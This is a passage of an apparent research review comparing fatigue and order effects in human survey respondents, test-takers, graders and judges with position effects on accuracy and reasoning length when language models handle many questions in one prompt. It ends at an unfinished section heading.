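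A language model keeps nothing between separate calls, so a tester can put one student answer in slot 1 of a batch of 25, then in slot 2, and so on through slot 25, with the same 24 neighbours each time. No study of people can do this. Repeating the procedure with the neighbours in different orders separates the effect of the slot from the effect of any particular neighbour. The procedure also gives a result for each item, whereas a study of people can give only an average over respondents.

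Xie and Alanwar used a design of this kind with 2,000 items per task. They compared each item's verdict in one batch with its verdict after four kinds of change:

| Change | Order of neighbours | Slot | Set of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | New | Same | Same |
| Reorder the whole batch | New | New | Same |
| Keep the slot, bring in new neighbours | New | Same | New |
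| Draw a new random batch | New | New | New |

A tester can separate the effect of an item's slot from that of its neighbours by subtraction. If moving each item to a new random batch changes 15% of decisions, and changing its neighbours but keeping its slot changes 12%, the slot accounts for the other 3 percentage points. To detect fatigue, the tester also needs correct answers, to check whether errors become more common in later slots.

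Verdicts from the same batch can influence each other, so 25 of them carry less information than 25 independent ones. Li and Ding therefore calculate uncertainty using the whole batch as the unit. Running one batch a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that batch but little information about other batches.

### Controls for tests on models

Four controls help to rule out other explanations: a single-item baseline, repeated runs, harmless rewording and equal text length.

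Slot 1 cannot serve as the single-item baseline because the rest of the batch is already in the prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues used only tasks that a model had solved alone in all three attempts, then measured the baseline in new runs. The new runs matter because some tasks pass this selection by luck. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row. If the tester assumed a baseline of 100% for that task, an unchanged success rate of 80% in a batch would look like a 20-point drop.

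Repeated runs of the same prompt show how much the answers vary by chance. Li and colleagues usually ran each test five times. A difference between slots is evidence of a position effect only if it is larger than this variation alone would produce.

Models can also react to trivial changes in a prompt. Xie and Alanwar measured this by renaming the item labels and rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. If rewording changes 9% of marks and moving an item changes 10%, position explains little of that 10%.

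Later items have more text before them as well as more items, so text length needs to be controlled. If the items are similar in length, each position has about the same amount of text before it in every shuffle. To separate the two causes, a tester can put an item after 5,000 tokens of irrelevant text and compare the result with the same item after 5,000 tokens of other items. If accuracy falls equally in both cases, text length is enough to explain the decline. The output limit also needs to be high enough for the model to answer every item, because a reply that is cut off leaves the last items unanswered, which can look like fatigue in the scores. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit in most of their datasets.

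## Experiments on tired respondents, test-takers and graders

Household surveys in poor countries can take hours because researchers want details of what a family earns, owns and eats. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied interviews with some 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, which averaged about two and a half hours. They divided most of the questionnaire into three blocks and randomly assigned each person one of the six possible orders. This moved a given question by up to about 30 minutes on average.

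Jeong and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of an extra hour. Some questions let people list any number of things, such as gifts of money to others. An extra hour cut the number listed by 26–64% in four of five categories and had no effect in the fifth, membership of rotating savings clubs. For other questions, the interviewer asked about each item on a fixed list, and the chance of a "yes" fell by 10–19% in four of nine categories. They summarise these results as a 10–64% higher chance of skipping a question, but the percentages measure the fall in what people reported.

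Because of these omissions, an extra hour lowered reported food spending by $4.12, or 25% of the average. The experiment moved questions by half an hour at most, so the differences it produced were about half as large as these hourly figures.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether people say "no" late in an interview only because they have learned that "yes" brings more questions. They used a shorter phone survey whose respondents had already answered it many times and knew from the start which answers would save them time. If learning were the whole explanation, the position of a question should not have mattered for these respondents. It still did, by similar amounts, which suggests that mental effort builds up during the interview. Jeong and colleagues think that deliberate shortcuts may also contribute.

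Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia's *Are We Done Yet?* (2020) found that people in rural Ghana reported less as an interview went on, over a much shorter stretch of questions. In each of 1,106 households, one person described the work of every member aged 14 or over, and each job they mentioned led to further questions. The respondent came first on the list, and the researchers randomized the order of the other members. Each place further down the list reduced the number of reported activities by 2.2%, although this part of the interview typically took less than 20 minutes.

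Ambler and colleagues estimate that about 8% of all work activities went unreported. The share was about 10% for women and 5% for men, and 10–12% for people aged 14–24 compared with 2.1% for those aged 35–59. Respondents normally list young people later, and each later place also leaves more of their activities unreported than it does for other people. A researcher using such data would therefore underestimate how much young people work compared with their parents.

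### When tired people say "don't know"

Unlike these two studies, a Bank of Canada experiment could check whether answers were right, because it used questions with correct answers. Chernesky, Voia and Huynh (2026), in *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, analysed a survey of 3,893 Canadians about cash and other ways to pay. The survey had about 50 questions and took roughly 20 minutes. A random half of the respondents answered three questions on interest, inflation and investment risk at the start, and the other half answered them near the end.

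| Question | Correct, early → late | "Don't know", early → late | Wrong, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 90.5% → 82.4% | 3.3% → 8.4% | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Inflation | 69.3% → 64.1% | 7.9% → 15.2% | 22.8% → 20.8% |
| Risk | 70.3% → 55.2% | 23.1% → 37.4% | 6.7% → 7.4% |

The share of correct answers fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, and "don't know" answers made up most of the difference. Wrong answers rose clearly only on the interest question, the easiest of the three. Many people who could have answered correctly therefore seem to have stopped trying, as satisficing theory predicts, rather than trying as hard as before and making more mistakes. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) had seen a similar pattern in nine experiments, where respondents chose "no opinion" options more often when a question came late in a survey.

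In the Canadian survey, the share of correct answers to the risk question fell by 17 percentage points among people who had only finished high school and by 8 percentage points among university graduates. Chernesky and colleagues suggest that graduates need less effort for such questions because they know the subject better.

Chernesky and colleagues also compared answers to a question about cash holdings that came in the middle of both versions. The two groups reported similar amounts, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. But they did not measure tiredness directly, and the questions about payments could have affected the later answers in some other way, such as by making people less confident about money.

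### Why one large experiment found no effect

Rahman and colleagues' survey in Bangladesh took about 75 minutes, almost four times as long as the Canadian one. Yet people who answered the questions about possessions early reported only 0.155 more possessions than people who answered them late. That difference is about 1.3% of the average of 11.58 and could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues point out that their survey was half as long as the one in Liberia and Malawi. This could explain why the two studies differ, but not why 20 minutes was enough to affect answers in Canada.

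The type of question may matter more. Jeong and colleagues found no effect on durable goods either, and no clear effect on farm tools. They were most sure of the effects on food, other spending, gifts and household emergencies. A tired person can still say whether the family owns a bicycle, but remembering a week's meals or calculating the effect of inflation takes work. Jeong and colleagues also cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of food that people reported by 8–17%.

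This explanation does not fit all the evidence. Jeong and colleagues also describe an experiment in Kenya in which Laajaj and Macours changed the order of tests of farmers' mental and technical skills and found no effect, although such tests take effort. The reported number of livestock, which should be easy to remember, may have fallen in Liberia and Malawi.

An average can also hide effects in some groups. In Bangladesh, people with less than six years of schooling reported 0.36 more possessions when the questions came early. People from households with more than four members reported 0.29 more, with a total value about 23% higher. Rahman and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are less certain than the main one, although the schooling result matches the pattern in Canada.

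### School tests

Large school tests provide far more data, and their questions have correct answers. In PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, students work for two hours, and different students get the same questions at different points in the test. *Females show more sustained performance during test-taking than males* (Balart and Oosterveen, 2019) analyses the 2009 results from 74 countries and regions. Performance declined less during the test for girls than for boys in all but three of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 56. In Ireland, boys and girls did equally well on the first question, but girls were 5 percentage points more likely to get the last one right.

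Such a gap can change what a test seems to show. In 58 places, boys did significantly better at mathematics and science at the start of the test. By the end of the two hours, girls had at least halved the boys' lead in more than half of these places, and had closed or reversed it in more than a fifth. A shorter test of the same subjects would have shown a larger advantage for boys.

Motivation seems to be related to the decline in performance without explaining the difference between girls and boys. In 42 countries, students who were more interested in reading kept up their performance significantly better. Girls were more interested in reading, but the difference between the sexes was still significant in 47 countries after Balart and Oosterveen took this into account. None of their other measures of motivation, attitude or personality explained the difference either.

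Other studies link the decline to effort and background. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* describes a study in which apprentices' effort fell during a test. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* cites research in which position effects in PISA were strongest among boys and students from poorer families. These correlations do not prove that low motivation causes the decline, because a student who finds the questions harder may lose both motivation and accuracy.

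The size of the decline varies between tests, and some results show an improvement instead. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a reading test for over 93,000 first-graders in which questions were 8% harder in the middle than at the beginning. In the German test that Rose and colleagues analysed, students did better on mathematics in the middle block than in the first. Their estimates imply that if half the students would get a question right in the first block, about 60% would get it right in the middle block after science and 54% after reading.

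Even when mathematics came last, scores depended on the order of the two earlier blocks. The same question would get about 58% correct answers when science came first and reading second, but about 46% when that order was reversed. *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance* describes a recent test of medical students with two question orders. One group did worse in the second half, while the other did about equally well in both halves.

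### Drift over a grading session

As a teacher works through a stack of assignments, marks may drift, or each mark may depend on the one before it. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li studied drift at a large American university that uses Canvas, an online system for submitting and marking work. They compared assignments that the same grader had marked at different points in the sequence, adjusting for students' earlier grades and other characteristics.

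Assignments that graders reached later got lower marks and more negative, less polite comments. Students whose work was graded later also requested regrades more often. Pei and colleagues take these requests as a sign that grading quality fell, not merely that graders got better at spotting mistakes. This is plausible, but students could also contest a fair mark because it was lower and came with a rude comment.

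Canvas sorts assignments by surname unless the grader changes the setting. In that order, students with surnames starting with A came 8th on average and those with Z came 40th. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports that students with surnames from A to E gained 0.3 points out of 100, while those late in the alphabet lost 0.3. The Hechinger Report gives the resulting gap of 0.6 points for surnames from U to Z. The effect is small, but the same students face it in course after course.

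Pei and colleagues did not assign the grading orders at random, so students with surnames late in the alphabet might have differed in some other way. But some graders worked from Z to A, and in their classes students with early surnames got the lower marks, which is hard to explain by differences between the students.

Drift can raise some marks and lower others. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, asked 240 people to rate five items, using each of the 120 possible orders twice. The two worst items got lower scores when they came later, while the best item got a somewhat higher score. The likely reason is that raters avoid extreme scores at first because they don't know what is still to come, then separate good items from bad more clearly once they have a better idea of the range.

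Five items are too few to tire anyone, and later ratings separated good items from bad ones more clearly. The average score could stay level because scores for good items rise while scores for bad ones fall. A tester who plotted only the average would miss this change, and one who tracked only a weak item could mistake its falling score for a sign that raters were becoming harsher.

### Dependence on the previous case

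A decision can also depend on the one just before it. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examines 150,357 asylum decisions by American judges. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and judges normally hear them in the order they were filed. On average, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference reached 3.3 points in some groups of cases. It was larger for judges who granted asylum in about half of their cases, and after two decisions in the same direction.

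Judges heard roughly two asylum cases a day, so a long session is very unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues also accounted for the time of day, in case hunger or tiredness affected decisions.

To estimate how many decisions this changes, they use the formula

share of decisions reversed = 2 × d × a × (1 − a),

where a is the share of cases granted and d is the drop in the chance of a grant after a previous grant. For a judge who grants half of all cases, a drop of 3.3 points gives 2 × 0.033 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.7%. This means that about one applicant in 60 would have had a different outcome if the order of cases had not mattered.

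The correct decision in an asylum case is unknown, but Chen and colleagues had better information about correctness in two other settings. In an experiment in India, bank loan officers assessed real past applications in random order, and the researchers knew how good each loan was. Among officers whose pay did not depend on accuracy and whose approval rates were not close to 0% or 100%, the previous decision changed the outcome of up to 9% of decisions. The effect was much weaker when pay depended more strongly on accuracy. Officers who spent longer on an application were also less affected.

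Baseball umpires judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and cameras record where it went. Chen and colleagues found that umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch, even when the ball went to exactly the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the data covered 1.5 million pitches, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*.

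The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of similar outcomes is unlikely to continue, even when each outcome is independent. A judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next case to be weaker before reading it. A contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look worse by comparison, could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the previous decision affected the next one, but the quality of the previous case made no further difference. This favours the gambler's fallacy, since a contrast effect should grow with the strength of the earlier case. They could not rule out contrast because their measures of quality were imperfect.

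The previous case can affect a judge's decisions without any decline over the session. Suppose a judge grants 50% of first cases, 45% of cases that follow a grant and 55% of cases that follow a denial. The grant rate is 50% in every position, so a graph of grants by position would be flat even though the previous case affects every decision after the first. Some model judges show a similar tendency to decide the opposite way from the previous case.

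Drift can also hide this kind of dependence. If a grader becomes harsher over the day, high marks cluster in the morning and low marks in the afternoon, so neighbouring marks look alike. In a simple comparison, this similarity could cancel out a contrast between neighbours. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for how many of the previous five cases the judge had granted when they measured the effect of the last one.

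### Sizes and shapes to compare with models

These experiments suggest several patterns to look for when a model answers or grades many items:

| Pattern | Size in people | Comparison to make with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer correct answers | 5–15 points between the start and end of a 20-minute survey (Chernesky and colleagues) | Accuracy on the same questions in early and late slots |
| Less detail | 2.2% fewer activities per position (Ambler and colleagues) | Number of relevant facts the model lists per item |
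| Harsher marks | 0.6 points out of 100 between early and late surnames (The Hechinger Report) | Average mark for the same work in early and late slots |
| Wider range of scores | Visible within five items (Wang and Pananjady) | Gap between strong and weak work in each slot |
| Reaction to the last decision | 0.5–3.3 points for asylum judges (Chen and colleagues) | Chance of acceptance after an acceptance and after a rejection |

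A minute of interview has no equivalent in a prompt, and the closest match is the number of earlier items. Projecting the human figures far beyond their original range would be unwise, though. If the loss of 2.2% per position in Ghana continued through a batch of 25, the last item would get about 41% less detail than the first, but households there typically had about six members to describe.

Smaller effects take more answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55% correct at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 160 independent answers from early slots and as many from late ones. Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 1,400 in each group, and a fall to 68% about 8,400. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points in marks with a standard deviation of 10 points takes about 4,400 in each group. Using the same items in both places reduces these numbers, while taking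 many answers from the same batch increases them.

A straight line is a reasonable first guess for the effect of position in a long list. Jeong and colleagues found that it fitted most of their declines well, but their data began about an hour and a half into the interview, after any warm-up would have ended. The German mathematics scores rose before they fell in some orders, and raters in the five-item experiment changed within the first few items. A tester should plot every position before fitting a line, and check whether the result holds without the first few.

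## Accuracy of models answering many questions in one prompt

A model that answers 100 questions in one prompt can fall short in three ways. Its average accuracy may be lower than when it gets each question alone, its accuracy may fall from the early questions to the late ones, or it may rarely get all 100 right. A fatigue effect would appear as the second of these, but the other two can occur without fatigue. Average accuracy can drop by the same amount in every position, and a model is less likely to get every question right as the number of questions grows, even if its accuracy on each question stays the same.

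### Why long batches rarely come out perfect

Suppose a model answers each item correctly with probability p, regardless of its position in the batch. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all n items right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per item | All 10 right | All 100 right | All 2,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

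If a model has a 99.9% chance of answering each item correctly, regardless of its position, and errors are independent, about six in seven batches of 2,000 items will contain at least one mistake.

Some studies report only the share S of n-item batches that a model got entirely right. A reader can invert the formula to estimate the accuracy per item as S^(1/n). For example, a model that gets half of its 50-item batches entirely right could be answering 98.6% of the items correctly. If accuracy per item really drops in larger batches, this estimate will fall as n grows.

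### Counting over thousands of easy items

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and twelve cheaper or open-weight models on batches of up to 2,000 items. The eight tasks were easy, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, and used only items that every model had answered correctly when given each item alone. The models gave one final answer per batch, which counted as a success only if it was exactly right.

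The models did slightly worse at roughly 20 to 100 items and much worse above 200. At 2,000 items, every model succeeded less than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this a collapse, but the falling success rate alone does not show that the models judged each item less accurately in large batches. A 20% success rate at 2,000 items still requires about 99.92% accuracy per item, and even a 1% rate requires about 99.8%. The formula is approximate here because opposite mistakes can cancel out in a count and a model can add up correct verdicts wrongly.

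Better evidence comes from a second version of the test, in which the twelve cheaper and open-weight models had to write a verdict for every item before giving the total. When Grok 4 Fast misjudged any items in a batch, it misjudged 117 on average. No batch had more than 2,000 items, so its error rate in those batches was at least about 5.9%, far more than occasional slips would produce on items it had judged correctly when they were presented alone. A lower success rate does not have to mean more misjudged items. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 38% of all batches in the first version, compared with 67% for Grok 4 Fast, but it misjudged an average of only 5.5 items in the second-version batches where it misjudged any.

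These results don't show where in the batch the errors fell. Chen and colleagues shuffled some batches twice and found nearly the same success rates, but a model that gets worse along the list would produce the same result. If it misreads a few of the last 20 reviews in every list of 100 and none of the first 80, shuffling changes which reviews it misreads, but the total is wrong about as often. Nor can the position of a mistake be worked out from the total. If a model counts 61 positive reviews instead of 60, the extra one could have come from anywhere in the list.

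One kind of failure did depend on position. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model gave verdicts for only the first few items and omitted the rest, almost always in batches of 500 or more. It suggested splitting the work into smaller batches in only 27 of these runs. The output limit of 20,000 tokens may be partly responsible, since it leaves 10 tokens per item in a batch of 2,000. Nearly 30% of the replies at that size were too malformed to score.

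Larger batches also contain more text, so Chen and colleagues tested length separately. They added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from about 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates at a given number of items stayed about the same. Across all runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

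The number of items therefore mattered more than the amount of text, at least for these tasks and lengths. But the formula also predicts this for a model with constant accuracy, because each extra item adds another chance of a mistake that makes the total wrong, while an extra sentence about green grass doesn't add an item to get wrong.

### Several hard problems at once

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) scored each answer separately, so they could measure accuracy by position. They tested 34 models, from small open-weight models to DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Most were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each prompt contained up to 12 questions from the same benchmark, with fewer questions for harder benchmarks.

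Putting several questions in one prompt had little effect on accuracy when the questions were easy. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.2% of grade-school maths problems right whether they were asked alone or in batches. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students, its accuracy fell from 81.7% when problems were asked alone to an average of 52.5% in prompts with two to five problems.

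Models that did equally well when asked one question at a time often did very differently when asked several in one prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | 1 problem | 3 problems | 5 problems | 7 problems | 9 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94.4 | 89.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.2 |
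| OpenThinker2-7B | 93.8 | 89.2 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0 | 83.7 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 49.4 |
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0 | 83.0 | 68.6 | 53.5 | 38.1 |

These are averages per problem, so the higher chance of at least one mistake in a larger batch cannot explain the decline. The scoring program may explain a little of it, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy in batches rose from 66.8% to 70.6% when Pan and colleagues had another model extract the answers.

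Accuracy also generally fell from the earliest questions to the later ones, and the drop was larger when prompts contained more questions. Differences in difficulty cannot explain this, because every question appeared once in every position. The prompts used consecutive questions from the benchmark, as in the simple Latin square described earlier, so a question that was not first always followed the same one. A hint or distraction in the preceding question could affect accuracy on single questions, but is unlikely to produce a steady decline averaged over a whole benchmark.

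Pan and colleagues give several reasons for the decline. DeepSeek-R1 often focused on the first question and skipped some of the others, despite an instruction to answer them one by one. Skipped questions and faulty reasoning accounted for 42% of its accuracy loss on the AIME problems. Weaker models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used a large share of their tokens on the first question, and Pan and colleagues say this left too little room for the rest. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer tokens on the first question when others followed.

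But lack of room for output is probably not the whole explanation. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens hardly changed the results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 66.8% on batched MATH500 questions with the lower limit and 65.8% with the higher one. Some small models repeated the same phrase endlessly, and a higher limit would only let them repeat it for longer.

The models that Pan and colleagues compared did better on the same set of problems when the easy ones came first than when the hard ones did, so the loss does not depend only on how many questions a model has already answered. Long reasoning on a hard early problem may interfere with later answers. Consistent with this, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained to reason briefly, got 67.1% of MATH500 problems right in batches of nine, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no such training, got 22.4%. Both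 scored 83.4% when given one problem at a time.

A strict limit on reasoning tokens can produce a similar decline for a simpler reason. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams in which all the questions shared one token budget. In 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Pro did no reasoning on 61% of the questions, mostly because it worked through them roughly in order and ran out of tokens.

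### Five facts in one answer

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so the later questions in a prompt come after a lot of text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that accuracy declined over a much shorter stretch of text. They tested 16 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each of 600 Wikipedia topics, a model answered five factual questions separately and then one long question that asked for the same five facts.

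In the long answers, the models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1% of the time, a drop of about 5 percentage points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model.

Another explanation is that the later facts were harder. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the five questions from each article and may have started with the best-known facts. The scores give this some support. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right when asked for them separately, so 51.3% for the first fact in a long answer is surprisingly high unless the first facts were easier. Comparing the answers to the separate questions by position would show how much of the decline comes from the questions themselves.

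Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers tended to cluster. After four correct facts in a row, the chance of getting the next one right was 57%, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves, but differences in how well known the topics were could also explain it. Half of the topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed. A model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a well-known topic, so it would be likely to get the fifth right even if its earlier answers had no influence. Replacing a correct earlier answer with a wrong one, and leaving everything else unchanged, would test whether they do.

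### Tasks on which batching costs little

In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general decline in accuracy. They gave seven models up to 100 short texts to classify in one prompt, for example by whether a film review was positive. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna, all now old. Average accuracy on the six tasks was 75.5% with one text per prompt and 72.3% with batches. GPT-4 did at least about as well with batches as with single texts in every condition.

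Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of position on errors. Their design suited the question well, because they drew the texts at random and made smaller batches from the first texts of larger ones. But their measure could miss a small effect. They plotted the share of all errors that a model had made by each point in the batch. If errors are spread evenly, the curve reaches 50% halfway through. If accuracy instead falls steadily from 75% to 69% over the batch, the average error rate is 26.5% in the first half and 29.5% in the second, so the curve reaches 47% at the halfway point. That difference is easy to overlook in a graph, although a six-point drop in accuracy is as large as some of the declines seen in people. The results do rule out a decline as steep as the one over five facts.

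The form of the answer affected accuracy much more than the number of texts did. When the models had to list the numbers of all the texts in a given class, one class per prompt, accuracy was 32 points lower than when they labelled the same texts in order. The gap was large even with three to five texts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B also usually did worse than their scores on single problems predicted when a prompt combined different kinds of reasoning problem, even just a few. Neither result looks like fatigue, which should be small in such short batches and grow as they get longer.

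Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested easy and hard questions on largely the same models, which makes it easier to understand why Wang and colleagues' results differ from Pan and colleagues'. The table gives averages over seven open-weight models, with Claude Opus 5 added for the science questions and one model left out for the one-word facts.

| Questions | Tokens written per question alone | Accuracy alone | Change in random batches of six |
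|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5,802 | 64.7% | −10.5 points |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 3,329 | 95.3% | −5.7 points |
| Integrals | 2,416 | 98.3% | −2.5 points |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Redux) | 1,188 | 82.9% | −7.5 points |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 952 | 94.0% | −2.3 points |
| Yes-or-no general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 503 | 66.9% | +2.4 points |
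| One-word facts (OneWordQA) | 349 | 86.6% | +1.9 points |

Batching reduced accuracy most on the science questions, which needed the longest working, and improved it on the two sets that needed the shortest. The classification tasks of Wang and colleagues also need little working. The pattern has an exception, since accuracy fell more on the exam questions than on the integrals, which needed twice as much text. Li and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy mainly to shorter reasoning, with length falling roughly as a power of the batch size.

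The model left out of the last row shows how scoring can make a model appear to lose knowledge. Its accuracy on one-word facts fell from 81.5% to 28.6% in batches of six, but it often failed to write its answers in the required format, so the scoring program could not read them.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake models make. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), four models corrected grammar in batches of 1 to 120 sentences. In larger batches, a larger share of their corrections was right, but they missed more of the real errors. The three stronger models did best overall with batches of 15 sentences. The missed errors resemble the omissions of tired survey respondents, but the task also required the models to change as little as possible, so correcting less was partly an improvement.

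### Repeating the same question

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) studied why models change correct answers when a user keeps questioning them. On maths questions, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, fell from 40.7% to 30.1% as the user repeatedly wrote "Think again". To test whether this was fatigue from the length of the conversation, He and colleagues repeated each of 500 of these questions nine times without any such comment. Accuracy then changed by only 0.2 to 2.8% between turns.

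This suggests that the user's doubts caused most of the drop. It is weaker evidence about long batches, because a model that sees the same question again can copy its previous answer. Even a bored person could give the same answer to a question repeated ten times. A closer test would be to ask the model ten or a hundred different questions, then repeat the first one in new words and compare the answers.

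### Position effects in newer models

Li and colleagues also measured accuracy at each position in batches of 20 MATH-500 problems, and compared it with the same model's accuracy when given each problem alone. For most of the seven open-weight models, the drop in accuracy grew towards the end of the batch. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of them, showed no such trend.

Li and colleagues suspect that training is the main cause of the difference. Two of the other models had the same design and 8 billion parameters each but different training, and one shortened its reasoning much more than the other at late positions, so size alone probably does not explain the difference. If they are right, a decline along the batch is specific to particular models, and developers may be able to remove it.

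A model's accuracy can be similar at every position even when it performs poorly. *Instruction Capacity* describes a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With few words on the list, models missed early and late ones about equally often. With 150 to 200 words, they missed late ones noticeably more often. With the longest lists, the difference disappeared because errors had spread over the whole list, so a tester who tried only those lists would have found no position effect. The words were instructions for a single report, not separate questions, but accuracy in a batch of questions could behave the same way, so a test should include several batch sizes.

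The newest leading model in these studies is Claude Opus 5, which Li and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond at a medium reasoning setting. On questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone, its accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when they were asked in batches of ten. In random batches of six, which also included questions it sometimes missed, its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. The two results are not directly comparable because the batch size and the choice of questions both differed.

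Both figures are averages over the whole batch. The position test used only MATH-500, and Claude Opus 5 was not run on it, so the model's drop in accuracy with ten questions per prompt may be concentrated in the last few questions or spread evenly across all of them.

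## Reasoning effort spent on earlier and later questions

A model that gets the 18th problem in a batch wrong may have put less effort into it than into the 2nd, or it may have put in just as much and still failed. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The closest available measure of effort is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes for each question.

### What a token count measures

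Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, collected 25 answers per question from eight versions of open-weight reasoning models on hard maths and science questions. Longer answers were more often wrong, with an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a negative correlation for puzzles and attributes it mainly to difficulty, because harder puzzles take more text and cause more mistakes.

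Because questions differ in difficulty, comparing the lengths of answers to different questions reveals little about how carefully a model worked on each one. It is fairer to compare answers to the same question in different settings. If a model writes 4,000 tokens on a problem given alone and 1,200 on the same problem in a batch, the problem's difficulty cannot explain the change.

The reasoning tokens a model leaves out may have been useless. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, it found the answer at once and then wrote about whether the question might be a trick. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, both now old, on questions from 13 benchmarks. When the models got questions in batches of 15 instead of separately, their reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710, yet average accuracy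 rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. On five number puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it got them separately and once when it got them together.

Some of that gain came from single questions on which the model kept rechecking until the connection timed out, which counted as a wrong answer. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from one test, SciTab, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1 stayed at about 70%, and this part may have nothing to do with reasoning. Still, the study shows that a model can write far less without doing worse. Fewer tokens indicate less care only if accuracy also falls and more reasoning would have prevented the errors.

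Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in the last few layers of computation. This share correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average. It could show whether a model puts less computation into each token late in a batch, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Dividing one trace among many questions

A reasoning model given 20 questions usually writes one long trace before it answers any of them, so a tester has to work out which part belongs to which question. Li and colleagues labelled their tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the model to write the label whenever it turned to a task. Everything after a label counts towards that task until the next label appears. If the model returns to Q01 after working on Q02, the later passage also counts towards Q01.

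With this method, if a model starts on question 7 without writing its label, the text counts towards question 6, and question 7 appears to get no effort. A model that leaves out more labels late in a batch would therefore seem to spend less effort on later questions even if it did not. This was rarely a problem for Li and colleagues, whose models named every task in 99.5% of traces. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond the figure was 92.9%, mainly because one model named all the tasks in only 61.5% of its traces.

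The last question has no label after it, so any closing remarks count towards it and inflate its total. Li and colleagues solved this by adding an extra question at the end and ignoring it. They therefore did not measure the final position in a batch, where a fatigue effect should be largest.

A model may also label a question without working on it, since some models begin by listing all the questions. Fan and colleagues therefore counted a question as attempted only if the model wrote at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it. Without this rule, in up to 56% of traces, the question that seemed to come first was one the model had only mentioned.

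### How much reasoning each question loses

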